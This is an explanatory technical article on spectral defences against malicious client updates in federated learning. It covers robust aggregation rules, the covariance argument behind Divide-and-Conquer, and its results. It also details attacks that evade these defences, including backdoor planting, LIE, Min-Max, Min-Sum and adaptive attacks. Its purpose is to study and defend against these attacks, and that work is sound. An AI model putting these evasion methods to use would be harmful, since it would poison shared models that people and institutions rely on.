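# Spectral defences against malicious updates in federated learning, and how they fail

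## Federated learning, malicious updates and the directions in which updates vary

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes and sends back the improved model. It cannot check how a participant produced its changes, because the records never reach it. A hacked phone or a dishonest hospital can therefore send changes that ruin the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

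Spectral defences, one family of countermeasures, treat the updates from a round of training as points, find the direction in which they vary most, and remove or down-weight participants whose updates lie far out along it. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, date that field to the 1960s, but practical methods for data with many dimensions are much newer.

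### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where a model that predicts the next word, for example, could learn from what people type without anyone uploading their messages. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model parameters. Each client adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, making several passes over its own data, and returns the result. The server then averages the returned parameters, weighting each client by its share of the training examples, so a client with 600 of 6,000 examples gets a weight of one tenth. The average becomes the new model, and the next round begins.

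In some systems clients return gradients, and in others they return new parameters or the difference between the new and old ones. Here, "client update" means any of these. Each participating client sends one update per round, a vector with one number for each parameter of the model. Even the small convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical figure for modern networks as above 2³⁰, about a billion. The number of clients also varies widely. A network of phones may have millions, of which a few take part in each round, while the three medical collaborations examined in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) have only four or six institutions each.

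### Why one client can move a plain average anywhere

In a model with a single parameter and five clients of equal weight, four honest clients might send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. An attacker who controls the fifth client can make the average −10 by sending −54, which brings the sum to −50.

The trick works for any target and any set of weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove it in one line. If the server computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the updates V, and client n wants the answer to be some vector U, it sends

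Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

An attacker must know the other updates to make the aggregate exactly U, but can wreck the model without knowing anything about them by sending any huge vector. Huge vectors are easy to spot. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, warn that a few faulty machines can still reduce accuracy considerably by sending only moderate values. Most of the literature deals with these moderate values.

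In this field, a client that can send any vector is called "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. "Malicious client" means the same thing here, and ε is the fraction of a round's clients that are malicious. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine a round's updates into one. The bias is the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and a good rule keeps it small whatever the malicious clients send. No rule can do this once ε reaches one half, because the server then cannot tell which group of clients is honest.

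### What attackers want, what they control and what they know

An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack preserves ordinary accuracy and makes the model err only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the examples of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked. The trigger can be an everyday object, such as the black sunglasses in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026). There, an image-editing model adds the sunglasses to some of the malicious client's photographs, and the client then trains for the backdoor and for normal accuracy together. Researchers measure untargeted attacks by the accuracy that remains. For backdoors, they also report the share of triggered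 inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Surveys such as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), also list attacks that steal private data, which require different remedies.

Attackers also differ in what they can control. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client's software then computes an update from them as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client outright and chooses its update directly, which is far more powerful. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants and a server that took plain averages, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to make the backdoor work half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 using data poisoning alone. An aggregation rule receives only the update vectors, so the usual analysis assumes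 model poisoning, which also covers the weaker case.

The remaining variable is knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, sort attackers by two questions, and later papers often use their scheme ("agr" is short for the aggregation algorithm):

| Attacker | Sees the honest updates | Knows the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | yes | yes |
| agr-only | no | yes |
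| updates-only | yes | no |
| agnostic | no | no |

All four receive the global model each round, as any client does. An attacker that cannot see the honest updates can estimate them by running the normal training procedure on the data of the devices it controls. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that the best-informed attacker has limited practical significance, since it would have to read every honest client's traffic. It is still useful as a worst case, because a defence that withstands it should also withstand the others, though a defence that fails against it may still work in practice. Assuming that an attacker knows the rule is a much weaker assumption. Attacks that exploit this knowledge are called adaptive, and they are a harder test of a defence than non-adaptive attacks.

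### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

The obvious repair is to replace the average with something less sensitive to extremes. Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients send these updates, the last of them malicious:

A (3, 2), B (1, 2), C (2, 3), D (2, 1), E (−3, −3).

The honest average is (2, 2). The plain average of all five is (1, 1), a bias of about 1.41.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The first coordinates in order are −3, 1, 2, 2, 3, with median 2, and the second coordinates have the same values, so the output is (2, 2) and the bias is zero. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, drops as many from each end as there may be malicious clients, and averages the rest. Here it averages 1, 2 and 2 in each coordinate, which gives (1.67, 1.67) and a bias of 0.47.

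Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole update instead of assembling one from parts. With n clients, of which up to f are malicious, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the update with the lowest score. In the example, two neighbours count for each update. All four honest updates score 2 + 2 = 4 and E scores 41 + 41 = 82, so Krum returns one of the honest updates, with a bias of 1. If Krum counted distances to all the other updates, two malicious clients could cooperate. One would send a remote vector to shift the centre of the updates, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which would get the lowest score.

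Krum discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, which for m = 4 gives (2, 2) in the example. (Blanchard and colleagues originally chose the m updates by running Krum m times, removing the winner each time, but recent papers usually rank the updates once.) Practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They judge a rule by its worst possible ratio of squared bias to the average squared distance between the honest updates and their mean. For 20 clients with 4 malicious, their upper bounds on that ratio come to about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 16.

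These rules need enough clients. Krum requires at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f malicious ones, so, as Malkani points out, it cannot protect a group of four hospitals if even one is malicious. Weighting clients by their share of the data can also let one client control the result. In a skin-lesion dataset that Malkani tested, one centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median returns that centre's update even if it is malicious.

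### How small errors add up

Taking the median in each coordinate limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the model is updated in the wrong direction even though the error is only 0.2.

In a model with many parameters, the attacker can do this in every coordinate at once. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, so an error of δ in each of d coordinates gives a bias of √(δ² + … + δ²) = δ√d. For example, an error of 0.01 in each of a million coordinates gives a bias of 10.

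The maximum size of δ depends on what can be assumed about honest clients. If the only assumption is that the honest values of each parameter have a standard deviation of at most σ, a fraction ε of them might lie as far as σ/√ε from the rest, which would shift the honest average by σ√ε. A trimmed mean has to discard such values because malicious clients could have sent them, so its error can be σ√ε in every coordinate, or σ√(εd) in total. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) confirms that neither the median nor the trimmed mean can guarantee a smaller error under this assumption, and that the best achievable bias is of order σ√ε, regardless of d, if σ bounds the spread in every direction and not just along each coordinate. For the digit-reading network above, with 4% of clients malicious, σ√(εd) is roughly 258σ and σ√ε is roughly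 0.2σ.

More favourable assumptions reduce δ but don't remove the factor of √d. Diakonikolas and Kane show that when the honest values follow a bell curve, the median's error in each coordinate is proportional to ε, but its overall bias can still be of order ε√d. According to *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021), when up to a third of the points are corrupted, the median is, with high probability, within 3σ of the true mean in each coordinate, and therefore within 3σ√d overall. Yin and colleagues proved that the median and trimmed mean are close to optimal in how their error falls as clients hold more data, but they note that the dependence on the number of parameters may not be the best possible.

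Krum compares whole vectors, but its guarantee still depends on the dimension d, since it holds only while the true gradient is longer than σ√d times a factor that grows with the number of clients. Gradients shrink as training converges, so this condition tends to fail late in training. Bareilles and colleagues bound a ratio whose denominator, the spread of the honest updates, is a sum over all coordinates. If every coordinate varies equally, a fixed ratio therefore still allows a bias that grows with √d. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, call the median and trimmed mean "weak" aggregators for this reason, and note that published attacks have produced biases this large in experiments.

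### Finding the direction of greatest spread

Updates can vary along directions that combine several coordinates, as well as along each coordinate separately. In the five-client example, the malicious update E is 5 away from the honest average in each coordinate but 7.07 away along the diagonal. With a million coordinates, a shift too small to notice in any one of them can be a thousand times larger along the direction that combines them all, which is the direction a spectral defence looks for.

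It begins by subtracting the mean of all the updates, here (1, 1), which turns them into (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2), (1, 0) and (−4, −4). The covariance matrix then records how these centred updates vary. Its diagonal entries are the average squares of each coordinate, (4 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 16)/5 = 4.4 for both. Its off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two coordinates, (2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 16)/5 = 4. The matrix is therefore

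[ 4.4  4 ]
[ 4  4.4 ]

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is also the variance of the points along that direction. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (8.4, 8.4), so the diagonal (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8.4. The other eigenvector is (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4. The variance of the updates along (1, 1) is therefore 21 times their variance along (1, −1), which makes (1, 1) the top direction.

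The projection of an update is its position along the top direction, which here is (1, 1). To compute it, we scale (1, 1) to length one, which gives (0.707, 0.707), multiply this by the centred update coordinate by coordinate, and add the products. The outlier score is the square of the projection.

| Client | Update | Minus the mean | Projection | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 4.5 |
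| B | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| C | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | 4.5 |
| D | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| E | (−3, −3) | (−4, −4) | −5.66 | 32 |

The scores total 42, of which E contributes 32, and their average of 8.4 is the top eigenvalue. Without E, the variance of the other four updates is 0.5 in every direction.

For a real model, the covariance matrix would need an entry for every pair of parameters, so many defences work directly from the updates. They stack the centred updates as the rows of a matrix and apply the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into perpendicular directions and the strength of each. The leading right singular vector is the top direction again. In this example its singular value is √42, about 6.48, and dividing its square by the number of clients, five, gives 8.4 again. "Spectral" here refers to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix,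 though for a few defences it refers to frequency transforms of the updates or to features that a neural network has learned.

Defences use these scores in different ways. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Divide-and-Conquer rule removes a fixed share of the clients, starting with the highest scores, while other defences remove or down-weight a few clients and then recompute the direction. The example gives one reason the choice matters. A and C score nine times as high as B and D, although all four honest clients are equally far from the honest average, because the malicious update has shifted the mean towards itself and A and C lie on the side away from it. A server that removed two clients based on these scores would lose an honest one along with E.

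## Why moving the average leaves a trace in the covariance

In the five-client example, the malicious update pulled the plain average 1.41 away from the honest average and raised the variance along the diagonal from 0.5 to 8.4. Spectral defences rely on an exact formula that connects these numbers.

### How much variance a shift costs

Let Δ be the vector from the honest average to the average of the malicious updates, and let D be its length. Malicious clients make up a fraction ε of the round, so the average of all updates is the honest average plus εΔ, and plain averaging has bias b = εD.

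Now consider only positions along Δ. The honest average lies εD to one side of the overall average, and the malicious average lies (1 − ε)D to the other side. If each group sat at a single point, the variance along Δ would be

(1 − ε)(εD)² + ε((1 − ε)D)² = ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)b²/ε.

Updates within each group also differ from one another, which adds more variance. If Σₕ and Σₘ are the covariance matrices of the honest and the malicious updates, the covariance of the whole batch is

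Σ = (1 − ε)Σₕ + εΣₘ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The matrix ΔΔᵀ contributes D² along Δ and nothing at right angles to it. In the five-client example, D² is 50 and the honest variance along the diagonal is 0.5. A single malicious update has no spread, so the formula gives a total variance in that direction of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 50 = 8.4.

Because of the division by ε, smaller groups of attackers must add more variance to move the average by the same amount. If 20% of the updates are malicious, they must sit 5 away from the honest average to move the overall average by 1, which adds 4 to the variance. If only 1% are malicious, they must sit 100 away, which adds 99.

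Whether a server can notice the extra variance depends on how much honest updates vary anyway. Suppose honest updates have variance σ² = 1 in every direction, 20% of clients are malicious, and all malicious clients send the same vector.

| | D = 5 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, εD | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variance from the honest updates, (1 − ε)σ² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance from the shift, ε(1 − ε)D² | 4 | 0.16 |
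| Total variance along Δ | 4.8 | 0.96 |

The server expects a variance of about 1 along Δ, so it can easily detect a total of 4.8. It would not detect a total of 0.96, which is slightly lower than the variance without an attack because identical vectors have replaced a fifth of the ordinary variation. The attacker can increase D to 1.12, for a bias of 0.22, before the variance reaches 1.

The formula also works in reverse. The top eigenvalue λ is at least as large as the variance along Δ, so λ ≥ (1 − ε)b²/ε, and therefore

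b ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)).

If a server measures λ = 0.96 and assumes that at most 20% of clients are malicious, it can bound the bias at 0.49 without identifying the malicious clients or locating the honest average. According to *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), lecture notes from the University of Washington, a small top eigenvalue certifies that outliers have not moved the average far, and when it is large, its eigenvector gives a direction in which to look for them. The notes prove a looser bound for a stronger attacker, one that sees all the updates before choosing which to replace and so can delete honest updates that would have pulled the average back. With the same numbers, this bound limits the average's distance from the average of all the original updates to about 1.34.

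### Why spreading out does not help

An attacker might try to hide by sending a different vector from each malicious client. The covariance of these vectors, Σₘ, cannot reduce the total variance in any direction, because variance is never negative. For a given bias, the variance along Δ is therefore smallest when all malicious updates have the same component along Δ.

For example, suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and the honest updates have an average of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction. If both malicious clients send (5, 0), the bias is 1 and the variance along the first axis is 4.8. If they send (7, 0) and (3, 0), the bias is still 1, but the variance along the first axis is 5.6. If they send (5, 7) and (5, −7), the bias is again 1 and the variance along the first axis is again 4.8, but the variance along the second axis rises from 0.8 to 10.6.

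Malicious updates that point in unrelated directions can escape notice, but they largely cancel out in the average. Diakonikolas and Kane explain this with honest points that have variance 1 in each of d directions, so that a typical point lies about √d from the mean, or 100 when d is 10,000. A malicious update 100 away in a random direction therefore passes a test of its length. If a malicious 20% all lie 100 away in the same direction, their lengths still look normal, but the average moves by 20 and the variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 1,600. A defence can therefore miss many outliers without much harm, provided it catches what Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers that move the average in the same direction.

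With the updates (5, 7) and (5, −7), the top direction is the second axis, which is at right angles to the bias. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) describes a version of this trick that needs only a few malicious points to determine the top direction. Those points sit far out on both sides of the honest average, while the rest sit together at a smaller distance in a perpendicular direction, where their scores are close to zero. A large top eigenvalue is still a sign that something is wrong, but the top direction alone may not identify the points that cause the bias.

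Lai and colleagues first discard or shrink very distant points, which limits how much variance a few of them can create. They then split the space in two according to how much the points vary in each direction. Most of the shift must lie in the half with more variance, so the plain average is safe to use in the other half. The algorithm keeps splitting the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where it takes a median. Filtering instead removes high-scoring points and recomputes the top direction.

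### From robust statistics to poisoned training data

Two groups found the idea independently in 2016. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) studied how to estimate the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution after an adversary had changed a fraction of the samples. Their "crucial observation" was that if a small fraction of corrupted points changes the mean a lot, many of those points must lie very far from it in some direction.

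Classical methods that avoided the median's √d error took impractically long to run. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, recall that they knew of no moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions on which anyone had computed the best classical estimates. The error of their own method did not depend on the number of dimensions. The error of Lai and colleagues' method grew with the square root of the logarithm of the dimension, but the method covered a wider class of distributions. It also handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions within seconds on a laptop. Older spectral methods only removed outliers outright, and their errors grew with the logarithm of the dimension.

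Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) brought the idea to neural networks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They studied data poisoning in ordinary training on a single dataset. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. To plant a backdoor, the attacker takes photographs of, say, cars, adds a small mark to each, labels them as cats and mixes them with the real cat photographs.

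To find the altered images, Tran and colleagues train a network on the contaminated data and record the features it computes for each image in a late layer. For each class, they subtract the average feature vector, find the direction in which the features vary most, and score each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction. They remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of altered ones, and train again from scratch. In their main results, the attack worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images before the removal. After retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

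The variance formula can also be checked against their measurements. Adding marked cars to the cat class moved the average feature vector by 7.3 and barely changed its length, from 89.4 to 89.7, but the largest singular value of the centred features rose from 1,017 to 1,884. With 500 altered images to 5,000 clean ones, the proportion in their plots, a shift of 7.3 adds a variance of about 539, so the largest singular value must be at least 1,720.

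The same test failed on raw pixels, which vary too much for the altered images to stand out. It works on learned features because training strengthens whatever predicts the label, and the mark predicts it very well. The test still worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single class of "pets", which increases the variation among clean images. In federated learning, nothing comparable separates malicious updates from honest ones, since a malicious client picks its vector directly and can choose how far from the honest updates to place it.

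"Spectral signature" now refers to both this method and the general effect. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code. The method's record on images is mixed. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images without a visible trigger and found that, for most pairs of classes, it caught none of them. *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, lists attacks that distort the learned features as an open problem.

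### When the top direction separates the two groups

Tran and colleagues also gave a condition under which the scores can tell the two groups apart, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adopted it for client updates. Let X be an update, μ the overall average and v the top direction, scaled to length one. The honest and malicious updates are ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t for which

- fewer than a fraction ε of honest updates have |⟨X − μ, v⟩| > t, and
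- fewer than a fraction ε of malicious updates have |⟨X − μ, v⟩| < t.

The expression ⟨X − μ, v⟩ is the projection from the earlier table, so the threshold on the outlier score is t². The accompanying lemma says that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the groups are separable whenever

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

For ε = 0.2 this means a distance of about 5.5σ between the two averages, which corresponds to a bias of about 1.1σ.

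The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction 1/k² of any set of values lies more than k standard deviations from their mean. This fraction is 0.2 when k is 2.24, so the threshold must be at least 2.24σ from the average of each group, which requires a gap of at least 4.47σ. The threshold applies to distances from the overall average, which are 0.2D and 0.8D for the two groups' averages. The gap is therefore 0.6D, or (1 − 2ε)D in general. Both published proofs leave out the factor 1 − 2ε. The constant 6 is large enough for ε up to about 0.05, but at ε = 0.2 the corrected proof requires a distance of about 7.9σ, allowing for a top direction that is not quite parallel to Δ. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", and for small ε the required distance is still of order σ/√ε.

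Separability also doesn't guarantee that removing the highest-scoring clients will remove most of the malicious ones. With 80 honest and 20 malicious clients, it allows up to 15 honest clients beyond the threshold and 3 malicious ones within it. If those 15 have the highest scores, a server that removes the top 20 will catch only 5 malicious clients. Real updates may separate much more cleanly. If both groups follow a bell curve along the top direction, a distance of 5.5σ puts only about four honest clients and one malicious client on the wrong side of the threshold.

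Below the required distance, the lemma doesn't guarantee that the server can identify any malicious client. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that this does little harm, because the malicious gradients that went undetected in their experiments had almost no effect on accuracy. That evidence is limited to the untargeted attacks they tried on clients with similar data, and their conclusion doesn't follow from the lemma. The bound on b from the top eigenvalue holds at every distance, so it limits the damage to the average even when the server can't identify the malicious clients.

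No aggregation rule can remove this grey area entirely. Suppose that 80 clients send 0 and 20 send 2.24. The 20 could be malicious, with an honest average of 0, or all 100 could be honest, with an average of 0.45 and a variance of 0.8, which is within a limit of 1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any estimate it makes will be wrong by at least 0.22 in one of them. Bahng and Zhang use an example of this kind to derive the σ√ε limit.

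### What the argument assumes

A total variance of 4.8 was suspicious only because honest updates had a variance of 1, so the argument needs a limit on how much honest updates vary in any direction. Without one, the 20 unusual clients in the last example could be honest and lie any distance away. Choudhary and colleagues treat such a limit as the minimum assumption for any provable defence, and suppose that the server can estimate it from a small set of clean samples. Lee and colleagues instead propose checking whether the top eigenvalue settles down as filtering proceeds. Stronger assumptions allow smaller errors. For example, if honest updates follow a bell curve with a known variance, the best achievable error falls from order σ√ε to order σε. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, which makes a separate cluster a sign of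 an attack.

Malicious clients must be a minority, because the covariance can show that there are two groups but not which one is malicious. The term ε(1 − ε)D² stays the same if the groups swap sizes. The malicious group can be identified only because the smaller group lies farther from the overall average. At ε = 0.2, it is four times as far away as the larger group, so its typical score is 16 times as high when the groups are tight. The ratio of scores falls to 2.25 at ε = 0.4 and to 1 at ε = 0.5.

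A third assumption links the average to the model. The formula limits how far the average can move in one round, but the defence is meant to protect the model's behaviour after many rounds. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr assume that a malicious update has an impact "if and only if" it deviates substantially from the honest ones along some direction. If that is true, an attack that does harm must show up in the covariance of the round in which it happens.

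The round must also include enough clients. The formula holds exactly for any number of clients, even five, but the defence depends on knowing what variance to expect from honest ones. A small sample can vary far more along its top direction than the distribution it comes from. The University of Washington notes guarantee that the honest variance is bounded, after setting aside a small share of the points, once the number of samples is of order d log d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions. Tran and colleagues' finite-sample version of the lemma has a similar requirement and raises the constant from 6 to 10. Few federated rounds have close to that many clients.

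Finally, the server needs each client's individual update. It can compute the average from the sum alone, but batches with the same sum can have very different covariances. Without the individual vectors, the server cannot find the top direction or score any client.

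## Divide-and-Conquer: removing clients along one direction

Divide-and-Conquer (DnC) is a spectral defence that scores the clients, discards a fixed number of those with the highest scores and averages the rest. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2021, and later comparisons of defences often include it. DnC uses the top direction but not the top eigenvalue, so it doesn't check whether the variance along that direction is unusually large, and it removes clients even when no one is attacking.

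### The procedure

The server first chooses how many coordinates to sample (b), how many clients to assume are malicious (m), a multiplier for how many clients to remove (c), and how many passes to make. There are n clients, and each update has d coordinates. Each pass has five steps.

1. Pick b of the d coordinates at random and shorten every update to those coordinates.
2. Compute the mean μ of the shortened updates and subtract it from each.
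3. Stack the centred updates as the rows of a matrix and find its leading right singular vector v.
4. Give each client the outlier score ⟨x − μ, v⟩², where x is its shortened update.
5. List the n − c·m clients with the lowest scores as good.

After the last pass, the server averages the full updates of the clients that appear on every list. In the five-client example, with b = 2, m = 1 and c = 1, client E has the highest score, 32, so the server drops E and returns the average of the honest clients' updates, (2, 2).

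Divide-and-Conquer samples coordinates to save computation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr put the time and memory for a singular value decomposition at order d³, which would rule it out for a model with a million parameters. Sampling also prevents an attacker who knows the algorithm from knowing which coordinates the server will examine. But a sample can miss an attack that changes only a few coordinates. If an attacker alters 1,000 of a million coordinates, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten of them.

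Extra passes make the result less dependent on one draw of coordinates, but they can remove many more clients. If nobody is attacking and each pass independently discards 20% of the clients, only about a third survive five passes. In practice the discarded groups would overlap more than this, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made only one pass in their main experiments, so those results don't show how much. They set b to 10,000 and c to 1, and gave DnC the true number of malicious clients.

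A real server would have to guess m. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the server assumes 5, at least five malicious updates remain even if the scores rank every client correctly. If it assumes 15, it removes at least five honest clients. With no attack and m = 10, it discards ten honest clients in every round. This does little harm when all clients hold similar data, because the other 40 provide similar updates.

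The right number of clients to remove also changes from round to round when the server samples clients. If it draws 10 clients from a pool of 50 that includes 10 malicious ones, it gets two malicious clients on average, but three or more in 31% of rounds and none in 8%.

### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested DnC against attacks that share one form. The attacker computes the average a of the honest updates it knows, chooses a direction p, and has every malicious client send

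a + γp,

where the number γ sets how far to go. They tried three directions: straight against the average (−a/‖a‖), against the sign of each coordinate (−sign(a)), and the negative of each coordinate's standard deviation, which pushes hardest where honest clients disagree most. An attacker can choose between them by rehearsing on a small simulated federation, for instance with 20 honest and 4 malicious clients. The choice matters a great deal. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the standard-deviation direction cost 36.8 percentage points of accuracy, while the other two cost 14.2 and 16.3.

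**A Little Is Enough (LIE)** makes a small change in every coordinate. If the honest values of coordinate j have mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, each malicious client sends μⱼ + zσⱼ or μⱼ − zσⱼ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the usual choice of z as the largest value for which

Φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − m),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the right-hand side is 24/40 = 0.6 and z is about 0.25. About 16 of the 40 honest clients then have values beyond the malicious one. Together with the ten malicious clients they form a majority of 26, which drags the median out to the malicious value.

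Such a small change adds up over many coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently with standard deviation σ, a shift of 0.25σ in each gives a distance of about 25σ over the 10,000 coordinates that DnC samples. The separability lemma asks for about 5.5σ when 20% of clients are malicious. (With only 50 clients, honest updates also spread well beyond σ along the top direction, so the real contrast is weaker than these numbers suggest.)

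**The Fang attack** on Krum sends a − γ·sign(a), starting with a large γ and halving it until Krum selects the malicious update. Because the search stops at the first success, γ can end up well below the largest value that would work. The version for the median and trimmed mean sets each coordinate by a separate heuristic.

**Min-Max** and **Min-Sum**, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced, don't require the attacker to know the aggregation rule. Both look for the largest γ that keeps the malicious update x within the cloud of honest updates. Min-Max requires its distance from every honest update to be no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates:

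maxᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances instead:

Σᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².

For any point x, the sum of squared distances to the n honest updates equals n‖x − a‖² plus a term that does not depend on x, where a is the honest average. Min-Sum therefore lets the malicious update lie as far from a as the farthest honest update does, but no farther. Min-Max usually allows a somewhat greater distance.

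In high dimensions, this allows malicious updates to lie far from the average. In the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions, honest updates lie about 100 from their average, so Min-Sum allows malicious ones to lie 100 away too. But a spectral defence is well placed to detect them, because they all lie in the same direction while the honest updates are scattered in unrelated directions.

With few dimensions the contrast disappears. Suppose E sends the Min-Max update opposite to the honest average in the five-client example. E can move 1.16 away from (2, 2), to about (1.18, 1.18), which shifts the plain average by 0.23. The top direction is still the diagonal, but A and C now each score 0.88 and E scores 0.87. DnC keeps E and discards A or C, which are honest and lie on the opposite side of the average from E. This raises the bias to 0.50, more than double that of the plain average.

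### The adaptive attack on DnC

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tailored an attack to each earlier aggregation rule by searching for the most damaging γ under that rule. The attack on Krum, for example, finds the largest γ at which Krum still returns a malicious update. Their adaptive attack on DnC, like the one on Multi-Krum, maximises γ on the condition that all m malicious updates survive the filter. The attacker knows the algorithm and sees every honest update, but doesn't know which coordinates the server will draw.

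To find γ, the attacker starts with a large value and tests whether the malicious updates survive. It raises γ if they do and lowers it if they don't, halving the step each time until the changes become negligible.

Because the malicious updates are identical, they all get the same score. With c = 1, they survive only if at least m honest clients score higher. Suppose that 20% of clients are malicious, that the top direction points towards the malicious updates, and that honest positions along it follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A quarter of the honest clients must then outscore the malicious ones, which is possible only if the malicious updates lie within about 1.5σ of the honest average. At that distance, DnC discards that quarter, mostly from the side away from the attackers, and the average of the survivors is off by about 0.5σ, compared with 0.3σ for plain averaging. DnC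 therefore makes the attack slightly more damaging at this distance, but it stops the attacker from going much farther.

### Results on identically distributed data

The main tests split each of three datasets evenly and at random among the clients, so every client's data came from the same distribution. CIFAR-10 (photographs) had 50 clients, MNIST (handwritten digits) had 100, and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes) had 80. In each case, 20% of the clients were malicious and knew all the honest updates.

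The table shows the loss of accuracy under DnC in percentage points. Brackets show the loss under the earlier rule that reached the highest accuracy against the same attack. AlexNet and VGG11 are image-recognition networks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Purchase | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy reached) | 67.6% | 75.5% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Fang | 3.2 (7.0) | 3.3 (8.5) | 0.8 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.3) |
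| LIE | 3.0 (5.9) | 1.7 (6.8) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.2 (0.5) |
| Tailored to earlier rules | 4.3 (36.8) | 3.4 (32.5) | 0.9 (3.4) | 1.8 (2.5) |
| Min-Max | 3.5 (27.8) | 2.5 (21.9) | 0.6 (1.4) | 0.2 (1.2) |
| Min-Sum | 2.0 (16.9) | 2.2 (10.4) | 0.8 (0.7) | 1.2 (2.2) |
| Adaptive | 6.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The fairest way to compare DnC with earlier rules is by accuracy under the worst attack on each, because whoever runs the server must choose a rule before knowing the attack. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the adaptive attack left a model trained with DnC at 61.5% accuracy, while the worst attack on Multi-Krum, the best earlier rule, left its model at 30.8%. The result with VGG11 is similar.

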